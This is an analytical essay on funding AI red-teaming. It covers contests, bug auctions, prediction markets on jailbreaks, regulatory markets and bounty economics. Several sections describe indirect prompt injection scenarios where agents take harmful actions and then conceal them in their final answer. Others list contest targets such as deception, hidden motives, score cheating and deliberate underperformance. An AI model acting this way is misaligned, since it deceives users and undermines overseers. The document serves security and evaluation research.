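Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2024). After several smaller contests, the company held one on AI agents from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. The money came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

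Finders tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. One model played a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records, for example, and another a drug salesman who must not charge more than the legal price for insulin. The organizers hid the models' names and introduced the jobs in four weekly waves. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the company divided the money:

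| Amount | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | Rank by number of successes, in the first three waves and overall |
| $45,000 | Every success, paid equally from three pools of $15,000 |
| $25,800 | $300 for the first person to defeat a given model in all of a wave's scenarios |
| $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who reported the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request |
| $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to succeed |

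A finder could score only once with each model in each scenario. The second row is very close to Tullock's model without the luck, since a person responsible for 1% of the successes received about 1% of the pool. The last row partly addresses the problem of unequal skill, because newcomers could win $100 without beating an expert. The prizes for needless refusals encouraged finders to look for the opposite fault. This was useful because a developer who learned only about successful attacks might respond by making its model refuse nearly everything.

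Automated judges gave instant verdicts, and finders who disagreed could appeal to human experts at the UK institute. This let the organizers handle a very large number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the main paper on the contest, reports about 1.8 million, by almost 2,000 people. Each of the 22 models failed in every scenario.

Gray Swan's summary of the results (2025) gives success rates from 1.47% of chats for the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Separate bounties can't provide this kind of comparison. But seven of the 22 models remained anonymous at their developers' request, so customers learned nothing about those. Success rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Gray Swan's totals work out to about 3.5% of chats, while the paper reports an average of 12.7%, which it describes as a share of user sessions.

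The prizes went to 161 people. The top five all finished with 924 successes, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably beaten every combination of model and scenario that counted toward the ranking. The main ranking did not reward them for finding a second, more worrying way to defeat a model they had already beaten.

The attempts did form a useful dataset. The organizers built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks, with at most five for each pairing of model and scenario, and tested it on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. Most models failed in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were the most likely to work on other models, which can help developers decide which attacks to study first. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes plans to keep the leaderboard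 private so that developers cannot train their models to pass the benchmark.

### Later rounds and the 2026 relaunch

The organizers hold contests repeatedly because developers change their models and attackers change their methods. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week round with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 13 models and 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants controlled one piece of outside material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

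To make the comparison fair, the organizers gave each participant a different set of false names for the models and listed them alphabetically, so the order varied from person to person. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading these figures as measures of security in real use. Participants could switch models freely and see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The ranking is more believable than the exact percentages. The deadline had concentrated people's attention, but it also ended the search while successes were still rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

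More frequent rounds partly solve this. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one round in the last quarter of 2025, another in the first quarter of 2026, and others in April, June, July and August. People who find a flaw the day after a round closes now wait weeks instead of a year, though they still have a reason to hold it back until the next round.

Gray Swan has also used a contest to study a dangerous capability. Its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 for hacking tasks in simulated networks between November 1 and December 14. Participants worked alone on some tasks and directed an AI agent on others, and the company planned to compare their speed and success to estimate how much the agent helped. A bounty could pay for a single impressive hack done with an agent, but that would not show whether the same person could have done it alone.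 A fair comparison still requires the tasks done with and without the agent to be similarly difficult.

In October 2026 Gray Swan redesigned its platform and opened a three-week contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. It offered $300,000, which Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes as the company's largest prize pool. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. New scenarios appeared each week until November 2. The event was a contest because it had a fixed pool and a limited run, though Reflection calls it a "public bug bounty".

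The rules reflect a change in what the models can do. In 2025 Gray Swan banned automated tools to keep the competition fair. The 2026 rules require a person to direct each agent under test, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from this contest and later ones. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that Gray Swan also attacks its own simulated environments beforehand to see whether an agent could escape. These precautions are more necessary in a contest open to thousands of people than in a private program for a few vetted finders.

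### Contests for misbehavior

Unlike a bounty, a contest can pay people for finding misbehavior that nobody defined or priced in advance. Judges see all the entries together and only have to decide which are best, so they can reward a finding that nobody had thought to ask for.

OpenAI ran a contest in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models with open weights, meaning anyone could download and run them. It offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, for flaws that nobody had reported. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) lists the areas of interest, including deception, hidden motives, and models that cheat to get a good score. OpenAI was also interested in models that can tell when someone is testing them or that deliberately underperform.

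OpenAI said experts from its staff and other leading labs would judge the entries. The criteria covered the severity and breadth of the harm, novelty, reproducibility, and insight into methods. OpenAI also promised a report and a public set of tests based on the findings the judges confirmed.

Open weights make this kind of judging easier. A judge can run exactly the same model as the finder, as many times as necessary, without worrying that the developer has changed it. The drawback is that OpenAI can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a finding can improve the next model or warn users of this one, but can't fix every copy.

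Weedon, who has run red teams herself, welcomed the contest but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. She points out that OpenAI wanted new flaws but didn't make clear which ones it already knew about. A finder could spend three weeks on a deception problem and lose because somebody at OpenAI had a similar one on file. She also asked OpenAI to explain how it would weigh different points of view and whether the findings would lead to changes. How it would weigh them seems the more urgent question for a contest, because finders need to know how judges will treat their work before they decide whether to enter.

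An earlier contest shows how quickly findings about misbehavior can become outdated. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the results. The organizers offered up to $250,000, with a grand prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000. They awarded 11 third prizes and no second or grand prizes.

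In one winning task, models had to complete a famous saying with a different ending. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending, apparently because they had learned it better. In another, models had to judge from the odds whether a bet had been wise, after seeing a lucky or unlucky result. Larger models tended to judge the bet by its result.

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues soon tried the 11 tasks on bigger models, the largest trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on the last it improved. Showing the models a worked example or letting them reason step by step helped further. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on the betting task.

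Most of the winning entries did not identify lasting laws about large models, but the prize was still worthwhile because each winner had to submit a dataset that other people could test models on. Without those datasets, it would have taken much longer to learn that the trend could reverse. The organizers also seem right to have withheld the $100,000 grand prize.

### Rewarding what a scorer can count

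Critics object that finders will produce whatever the scoring rule counts. In the spring 2025 challenge, the rule mostly counted model and scenario pairs, so a finder could gain more by applying one reliable method everywhere than by looking for something new.

Later data suggest this is a real problem. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that were almost identically worded. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios against nine models. The organizers removed exact copies from the data, but these differed slightly, so they stayed in. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how best to handle repeated use of one strategy.

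Whether sixty-three successes count as one flaw or many depends on what the sponsor wants to know. A method that works against nine models is more alarming than one that works against a single model, and a count of successes captures this, but it does not show a developer how many separate problems to fix. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of successful attacks can be one attack repeated many times. A developer that treats the number of successes as a measure of what it has learned could therefore make its model worse.

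Organizers have responded by changing how they score entries. In a $10,000 contest on prompt injection in email, described in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams earned bonus points for solving levels that few others had solved. The bonus encourages teams to work on neglected parts of a problem, although they can't know how much a level is worth until the contest ends. In another contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it succeeded in several test cases, so that a single lucky run would not score. About 7% of submissions passed.

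These changes improve the score, but it is still a count. The alternative is to have people judge the entries, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but then finders have to guess what the judges will like. Precise targets attract better finders, so it makes sense to award most of the money by a published score. A sponsor could still reserve a fixed share of the pool, perhaps a fifth, for entries that would have scored badly but that a panel finds surprising. Gray Swan has tried judging by interest alone, but on a very small scale. Its *DEF CON 33* contest, held for a hacker conference, offered four prizes of $250 for the most interesting attacks.

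## The case for subsidized markets

In a bounty or a contest, the sponsor must decide how much to pay for flaws nobody has seen yet. Supporters of subsidized markets want the payment to depend on information that arrives later, such as how long a flaw took to find, how much it differs from earlier ones, or how unlikely other people thought it was.

People use the word "market" for three different proposals, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. In a testing market, finders sell flaws to a developer through an independent organizer. In an information market, people trade contracts on whether a model will fail a test. In a regulatory market, the government requires developers to buy testing from private firms.

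### Selling flaws at a price that moves

The idea of a testing market comes from software. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a proposal by Stuart Schechter in which the reward for a bug starts low and rises until somebody claims it. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour. (The rate is printed as $1 a day, but the totals only work with hours.) It reaches $436 after 14 days without a report and returns to $100 when somebody reports a bug. A finder can take the current reward or wait for a larger one, at the risk that someone else will report the same bug first.

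Ozment points out that this is really an auction with one buyer, in which the price climbs until a seller accepts it. The sponsor does not have to guess what a bug is worth, because easy bugs sell early at low prices and the price rises as they run out. The sponsor can also estimate the cost. If the minimum reward is R₀, the reward grows at a rate r, and finders report v bugs during a period t, the total is at most

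vR₀ + rt

With the figures above, this comes to $5,000 plus $8,760 for 50 bugs in a year. A trusted third party checks the reports and makes the payments, so the software company can't accept a report and then refuse to pay for it.

Finders have to learn how a product works before they can test it, and an opening reward of $100 may not persuade them to start. Ozment therefore recommends high rewards at first. The company should also commit to a minimum total or duration and leave the money with the third party.

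This auction would work badly for most flaws in AI models. Finders in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest averaged about 86 successes an hour, and a reward that reset to its minimum that often would never rise. Schechter's rules pay less for a minor defect but still reset the whole reward, so someone close to finding a universal jailbreak could lose most of the expected payment because someone else reported a minor flaw, such as a rude joke. A sponsor could fix this by offering a separate rising reward for each kind of flaw. Universal jailbreaks would probably suit such an auction best, since they are rare and both sides can agree on a test for them.

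Rehse and colleagues base the reward on the flaw's harm and novelty instead, but do not give a formula. Suppose validators score harm and novelty from 0 to 1, and the organizer pays $10,000 times the product of the two scores. A flaw that scores 0.9 for harm and 1 for novelty earns $9,000. A reworded copy of it, with a novelty score of 0.05, earns $450. A new but mild flaw might earn $2,000.

Paying for novelty handles repetition better than counting successes does, but it is expensive. At these rates, the first of the 63 nearly identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found would earn $9,000, and the 62 copies would earn another $27,900. The organizer would need to set the novelty score of an obvious copy at almost zero, and it takes experiments to learn whether novelty payments lead finders to try new kinds of attacks.

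The developer pays for all this, which Rehse and colleagues consider an advantage. A model with fewer flaws costs less to put through the process, so the developer has a reason to test it thoroughly beforehand. The payments also make the developer bear some of the cost that an unsafe model would impose on others. The government could offer small companies discounted capital or grants. Finders would benefit too, because models resemble each other and skills learned on one developer's model may work on another's.

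A developer can reduce its bill by choosing an organizer with lenient validators. Rehse and colleagues compare their proposal to financial auditing, where companies pay outside firms to examine their accounts. They want the organizer, finders and validators to be fully independent of the developer, but that independence is hard to maintain if the developer can switch organizers. A regulator could assign the organizer, or developers could pay into a common fund to hire one.

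It also matters who else can buy a flaw. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* compares a broker, which pays for flaws and tells its clients about them, with a public body, which pays nothing and warns everyone. It finds that an unregulated broker almost always leaves society worse off, because the broker has an incentive to leak information about the flaws. A testing market in which only the developer receives the flaws avoids this problem.

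### Betting on whether a model will fail

In an information market, nobody has to score novelty. If a contract pays $1 if someone finds a universal jailbreak by June 30, a price of 10 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 10%. An opposite contract pays $1 if nobody does.

Traders in such a market need someone to trade with, and few people will have an opinion on any given model and test. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) solves this with a market scoring rule, which acts as an automated trader when there are many participants and still rewards a good estimate when there is only one. The logarithmic version is the best known. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that getting an estimate from a group with such a rule costs no more than getting one from an individual.

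A program sells both contracts at prices given by a formula. If traders hold y contracts that pay on a jailbreak and n that pay on no jailbreak, the cost function is

C(y, n) = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and anyone who buys contracts pays the resulting increase in C. The price of one more "jailbreak" contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The sponsor chooses b. With b = $10,000 and no contracts sold, the price is 50 cents and C is $10,000 × ln 2, or $6,931.

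This is also the most the sponsor can lose. If somebody demonstrates a jailbreak, the sponsor owes y dollars and has already collected C(y, n) − $6,931. But C(y, n) is always greater than y, because the logarithm contains e^(y/b) plus a positive term. The sponsor therefore loses less than $6,931 however many people trade. The same argument applies if nobody demonstrates a jailbreak.

A larger b makes the market more expensive and the price steadier. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) explains that the maximum loss is inversely proportional to the price's sensitivity to trades. A sponsor who wants each purchase to move the price half as far must risk losing twice as much.

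A trader who moves the price from p to p′ and turns out to be right makes a profit of b · ln(p′/p). Suppose the price has fallen to 10 cents when a finder discovers a universal jailbreak. The finder pays about $28,900 for about 51,400 contracts, which pushes the price to 95 cents. After the finder demonstrates the jailbreak, the contracts are worth about $51,400, so the finder earns about $22,500.

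The sponsor pays only about $6,400 of this. The other $16,100 comes from the traders who had pushed the price from 50 cents down to 10. Together, they would have made about $5,900 if nobody had broken the model by June 30.

The finder's profit therefore depends on how surprising the discovery is, and each halving of the earlier price adds $6,931. A $25,000 bounty pays the same for a jailbreak that everyone expected as for one that experts thought impossible. In the market, the people who were confident that the model was safe pay the finder.

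This depends on other traders pushing the price down before the finder arrives. If nobody has traded, the price is still 50 cents and the finder earns only $6,400. To match the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak, the sponsor would need to set b at about $78,000 and risk losing $54,000, which is more than the bounty would cost. The sponsor could instead open the market at 10 cents, but with b = $10,000 it could then lose up to $23,000, because no other traders would have paid to bring the price down.

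Skeptical traders also have good reason to stay away. Someone who bets that a model is safe may be betting against a person who has already broken it. Professional traders who suspect that the other side knows more usually demand a better price or refuse to trade. So a sponsor will probably have to pay most of the reward itself.

Unlike bounties and contests, the market pays for a careful search that finds nothing. Suppose a team spends two weeks attacking a model without success and concludes that the chance of a jailbreak by June 30 is 20%. It can buy "no jailbreak" contracts until the price implies that estimate, and it will make $4,700 if no jailbreak is found by then. Any further contracts would cost more than the team thinks they are worth, so it does best to stop at its honest estimate. The developer then learns that competent people tried and failed, which they would have had little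 reason to report to a bounty program.

### A price without an explanation

One objection to information markets is that a price can show that a flaw exists without showing what it is. If the price jumps from 10 cents to 95, the developer knows that somebody has probably broken the model but doesn't know what to fix. Criminals can see the same price and know that their own search for a flaw is more likely to succeed.

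The usual reply is that the contract should pay only after somebody gives a referee a method that passes an agreed test, so the finder has to reveal the flaw before anyone can collect. The security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat describes a version for software. The market's rules specify a computer's configuration, and an attacker proves a flaw by capturing one of the secret "flags" stored on the computer. The equivalent for an AI model is a fixed set of forbidden questions and a rubric for grading the answers, as in Anthropic's bounty.

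The reply works for the first flaw. The contract pays out once somebody demonstrates a universal jailbreak, so someone who finds a completely different one has no contract to trade until the sponsor opens another market. The sponsor also has to write the test in advance, so nobody can trade on misbehavior that no one has thought of. And a finder may withhold a flaw until shortly before the contract expires, which a sponsor can discourage with short contracts or a payment that shrinks over time.

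A market can also hide trades. In a design that Frongillo and Waggoner build on, the program adds random noise to the prices it publishes, so nobody can infer much about any single trade. In earlier designs, people could make money by betting against the noise, which exposed the sponsor to unlimited losses. Frongillo and Waggoner restore a fixed limit on those losses by charging a small fee on every trade and enlarging the market as more people join. But the protection applies to trades of about one contract each. A finder who wants 51,400 contracts would have to trade thousands of times, and the pattern would be visible.

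Trading could also help finders cooperate. *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* gives the example of Beth, a programmer who pays $40 for contracts that will be worth $200 if somebody fixes a bug within two weeks. She solves part of the problem, realizes she can't finish, and publishes what she has done. The bug now looks easier to fix, so she can sell her contracts to Charles for $80. She makes $40 whether or not he succeeds, and he makes $120 if he does.

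Similarly, a finder whose jailbreak works on five questions out of eight could buy contracts, share the method and sell the contracts to someone who can complete it. A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives that finder much less reason to share. Unlike a partial fix, a partial jailbreak is harmful to publish, so finders would have to share only with other vetted finders. The proposal has a prototype and a simulation, but no results from real trading.

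The money doesn't have to come from a sponsor either. In 2005 Rainer Böhme presented "remote root derivatives", contracts that pay out when somebody shows how to take control of a system remotely. In *Vulnerability markets*, he imagined a financial company publishing a daily index of how hard an operating system was to break. His 2006 comparison of market approaches covered such exploit derivatives along with bug challenges, vulnerability brokers and cyber-insurance.

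The customers for these derivatives would be people who depend on the software. In sirdarckcat's example, Carlos maintains websites for about 100 small businesses and has a lot of extra work whenever someone finds a hole in a plugin. He pays $10 for a contract that will pay $100 if someone finds one within a year. Anyone who discovers a hole can buy the same contracts, report the hole and collect the payout. Carlos and others like him would thus pay for the security research they need, and popular software would attract the most money.

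A company that runs its customer service on a language model could protect itself in the same way. This protection would be expensive, as sirdarckcat acknowledges, because the contracts pay everyone who holds them, not only those who suffer a loss. The model's own engineers could also use the contracts to profit from flaws they already know about, so the market would need rules on insider trading.

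### Paying for each improvement

In an ordinary contest, finders hide their methods from each other and most of the losing work is wasted. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) make this complaint about the Netflix Prize in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*. The prize offered $1 million to the first team to improve Netflix's film recommendations by 10%, so it would have paid nothing for a 9.9% improvement and nothing extra for a 20% one.

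Their alternative publishes a single shared solution that anyone can change. Each participant bets that a change will make the solution better. When the betting closes, the organizer reveals test data that nobody has seen and measures the error L of every version. A participant who changed version w into version w′ earns

L(w) − L(w′)

multiplied by whatever sum the organizer has attached to each unit of error. A participant who made the solution worse loses money, so everyone has to deposit enough to cover a possible loss. The organizer can hand out vouchers to people who are reluctant to risk their own money.

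Suppose the shared solution is a program that predicts which requests will make a model misbehave. Its error rate starts at 20%, and the sponsor pays $10,000 for each percentage point of reduction. Ana reduces the error to 15% and earns $50,000. Ben builds on her version, reduces it to 12% and earns $30,000. Carla's change raises it to 13% and costs her $10,000. The sponsor pays $70,000 in total, or $10,000 for each of the seven points from 20% to 13%. The intermediate versions always cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the overall improvement.

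Hanson's market is a special case of this mechanism in which the shared solution is a probability. The general version would suit work in which people build on earlier improvements, such as predicting where a model fails or improving a filter that detects jailbreaks. It is less suitable for discovering new kinds of flaw, because a change earns money only if it improves performance on the test data. Someone who finds a flaw of a type missing from that data, even an important one, earns nothing. The sponsor also has to be able to publish every version safely, which rules out a shared collection of working attacks.

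### Requiring developers to buy testing

In a regulatory market, government authority backs the demand for testing. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose among them and switch. The regulators would decide which methods to use and could have the power to demand audits or impose fines.

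Licensed regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Clark and Hadfield do not want them to compete on how strict they are, so a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its license. For drones with facial recognition, for example, the government might test a regulator's procedures by trying to break into the software of the companies that regulator oversees.

The main advantage of subsidized markets is that they would bring private money and talent into testing. Clark and Hadfield expect some safety researchers to leave AI companies and start firms that sell their expertise. The government would then supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. A private regulator could use the fees it collects to run bounties or contests, though it would not have to pay for individual flaws.

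Clark and Hadfield acknowledge dangers in their plan. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there isn't enough business to support competing regulators. A regulator may also go easy on its customers to keep them. Clark and Hadfield discuss the role of private credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis as one warning. Their plan reduces these dangers only if the government can measure results for itself and is willing to revoke licenses.

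How the government pays regulators matters a great deal. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment rules in a mathematical model. Under "bounty incentives", a regulator gets paid only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. Under "vigilant incentives", every regulator gets paid but has to return the money if the government later discovers unsafe behavior the regulator missed.

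The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. Investing costs 1 unit per company and gives the regulator a 60% chance of detecting unsafe behavior, while a regulator that doesn't invest detects nothing. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe. Unsafe companies develop AI 1.5 times as fast but risk a disaster, and they must slow down if caught. Regulators and companies occasionally try something new and tend to copy whoever is earning more.

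With a government payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's profit per company is as follows:

| What companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't invest | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator invests | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

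The result depends on the companies in the last row, which behave when testing is good. A regulator that invests under the bounty rule therefore has nobody to catch and loses its whole investment. A larger bounty would not help, because the regulator still wouldn't collect it. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies remain unsafe in the cases where society most wants them to be careful. Under the vigilant rule, the regulator earns 0.20 by investing and nothing otherwise, so many regulators invest.

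If companies come to act safely all the time, a regulator can earn 1.20 by doing nothing, so not all regulators stay alert and unsafe behavior eventually returns. A very large payment would keep more of them alert, but Bova and colleagues find that it also leads regulators to punish companies for risks that society would want them to take. When they replace the private regulators with a government agency that always tests well, unsafe behavior disappears in the cases where it matters most, but the excessive punishment becomes much worse.

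The result is weaker evidence against ordinary bounties than its name suggests. It depends on companies seeing how hard their regulator is looking, but a developer cannot easily observe thousands of anonymous finders. Finders in a public bounty also don't need to build a lasting business from it. The warning does apply to firms that test models for a living. If they earn money only when a model fails, the best of them will lose income as developers improve, and may have left the market by the time a new model brings new flaws.

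The vigilant rule also has a practical weakness, because somebody has to discover what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues assign this to the government, which would need considerable expertise. A public bounty could do part of the job. For example, a testing firm might receive a fee of $100,000 and forfeit half if an outside finder demonstrates a serious flaw within its scope in the next six months. The share at risk would have to be modest because, as Bova and colleagues warn, private regulators may not enter a business in which one failure can ruin them.

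### How little anyone has tried

The Swiss company WabiSabiLabi opened an auction site for software flaws on July 3, 2007. *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) reported that security researchers liked the idea of a fair market price but objected that nobody knew who was running the site, and that selling flaws was unethical when the vendor could fix them. Private sales were also difficult. *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (Redmond Magazine, 2007) describes how Charlie Miller sold one flaw to the US government for $50,000 but had trouble finding buyers. In one case, the vendor fixed the flaw before he could complete the sale. A standing sponsor would have solved the problem of finding buyers, but not the problem of vendors fixing flaws before a sale.

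Exploit derivatives remained an idea. *Exploit Derivatives & National Security*, a 2007 paper by Micah Schwalb, called a market in them hypothetical and argued that even a pilot would need a new law to protect it.

Almost no markets cover flaws in AI models. The closest examples are small markets on Manifold, a website where people bet mainly with play money. One, *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench*, is about a test of whether chatbots encourage users' delusions. Another, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, is about when a leading open-weight model will be about as hard to break as ordinary software such as Chrome. At one point, traders put the chance at 51% by the start of 2027 and 83% by the start of 2030. Neither market pays anyone to demonstrate a flaw, and the largest sum shown on either page is 225 units of play money.

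These markets show how hard it is to write a contract. In Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, someone asked whether a company could satisfy the condition by banning every user who attempted a jailbreak. In another market, users disagreed about what would prove that a model had reached ASL-3, one of Anthropic's levels of danger. One thought the evidence was insufficient, while another argued that a model was at that level if its developer had to take the corresponding precautions. Such arguments would be much more bitter with $50,000 at stake.

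Neither a general lack of interest in betting nor the cost of a trial explains the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction markets have grown from millions to billions of dollars a month, although sports account for 81% of the volume on Kalshi, one of the two largest. With b = $100, a sponsor could open a market on each of 50 tests and lose at most $3,466. A finder who moved the price in one of them from 10 cents to 95 would earn only $225, too little to pay for a serious search. But the sponsor would learn whether anybody wants to trade on a model's flaws and whether referees can settle the contracts without a dispute.

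## Who takes part, and what higher pay buys

How much a sponsor must pay for a serious search is easier to study in bounties than in markets, because some bounties have run for years and changed their rewards. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours, Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*. Supporters of higher rewards think that more money attracts better searchers, while skeptics expect it to bring only more reports.

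### Google's July 2024 reward increase

The best evidence comes from Google's main bounty for software flaws, whose rewards had barely changed since 2013. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 but left most rewards for its least important products unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mostly at Google, uses the company's internal records to compare the bugs reported before and after the change. The records cover January 2023 to December 2024 and contain 957 distinct bugs from 487 people.

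After the increase, Google received about 13 more bugs a month. To judge whether that is a lot for the money, economists use elasticity, which measures how strongly supply responds to price:

elasticity = % change in bugs per month ÷ % change in average reward per bug

The number of bugs rose by 37% and the average reward by 177%, so the elasticity was 0.21. An elasticity of 1 would mean that the number of bugs grew by the same percentage as the reward.

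| | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit." These reports tripled, but the interval is so wide that the true response could be weak or very strong. The interval is even wider for bugs in Google's most sensitive products, running from 2.20 to 32.44 around an estimated elasticity of 7.24. Google went from receiving roughly one such bug every three months to more than three a month. With so few bugs at the start, one or two more or fewer would have changed the estimate greatly.

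The averages imply that Google's monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Much of the extra money probably paid for bugs Google would have received anyway. A sponsor can limit this waste by raising only the rewards for the flaws it most wants reported, as Google largely did.

### Did the money cause the increase?

Bug reports might have increased in the second half of 2024 even without a higher reward, so Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the reward increase and measured the jump between them in July. They estimated a jump of about 10 bugs a month overall, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more, so the evidence that the higher reward raised the total is weak. The jump of 2.3 a month in the most sensitive products is statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the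 jump of about 4 a month in high-merit bugs narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.067).

They also looked at two Google bounties whose rewards had stayed about the same since 2022, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. If something other than higher rewards, such as better tools, had made everybody report more bugs, these programs should have grown too. The two programs together received 367 bugs from 199 people, and no type of bug became significantly more or less common. Hardly anyone moved between these programs and Google's main bounty, so the main bounty did not grow at their expense.

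But two programs are a small comparison group, and they cover different software. Their average reward also rose by 76% even though Google had not raised their prices, because the average depends on which bugs people report. Some of the 177% rise in the main bounty's average reward may have the same cause, in which case the elasticities do not measure only the response to price.

When Google raised the rewards, it also redrew its product categories, which may have affected how many bugs counted as being in the most sensitive products. The merit label does not depend on those categories, so the rise in high-merit bugs is the more convincing result. In October Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, with its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud bugs, the total number of bugs no longer rose, but the number of the most valuable kinds still did.

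Six months is also a short period for bugs that can take months to find. The total kept growing in 2025, but by then AI tools had spread and other companies had raised their rewards. Finders seemed to report the most valuable bugs less often later that year, perhaps because they had already reported the easier ones. A reward increase may therefore cause a burst of discoveries rather than a permanently higher rate.

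### A few very productive newcomers

After rewards rose, about as many newcomers submitted a first report each month as before, and most newcomers never find a real bug. But a small group who arrived after the increase found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. People who already took part changed what they looked for and found a larger share of the most valuable bugs. Bugs in Google's ordinary products fell from about 29% of the total to 14%.

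Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of finder. Incidental finders come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make a report worth writing. Professionals earn a large part of their income from bounties and go where the pay is best. This would explain why the pay increase changed the quality of the bugs more than the number of people reporting them.

Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounty programs, but the data can't show whether they did. If so, part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense. This matters little to Google, but it is important to a government or charity that wants safer models from every developer. Such a sponsor would do better to fund a joint program than to help developers bid against each other for the same few people.

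### What may not carry over to models

Google could count distinct bugs because its engineers merged reports that shared an underlying problem. Merging reports this way is much harder for a model's flaws. If a developer doubled its rewards and received twice as many successful jailbreaks, the additional jailbreaks might reveal new flaws or just repeat what the developer would have learned anyway.

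Easy flaws may also be more plentiful in models. Wang and colleagues think the low elasticity for ordinary bugs could mean that finders were already reporting nearly all the easy ones they could. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes kept rising in line with attempts. A higher price per success would probably bring many more successes, so elasticity may not be low for a model that breaks easily. The Google result is a better guide to rare flaws with a clear test, such as universal jailbreaks.

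The supply of professionals also differs. Experts in web security can choose among many companies' bounties, so Google only had to outbid the others to attract them. Few programs pay for universal jailbreaks, and the ones focused on biology require expertise that most hackers lack. Higher rewards may have to motivate people to learn a new skill, which takes longer than switching from one company's bounties to another's. When a program is invitation-only, raising the reward does not bring in people the sponsor won't admit.

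### Skill and persistence in AI contests

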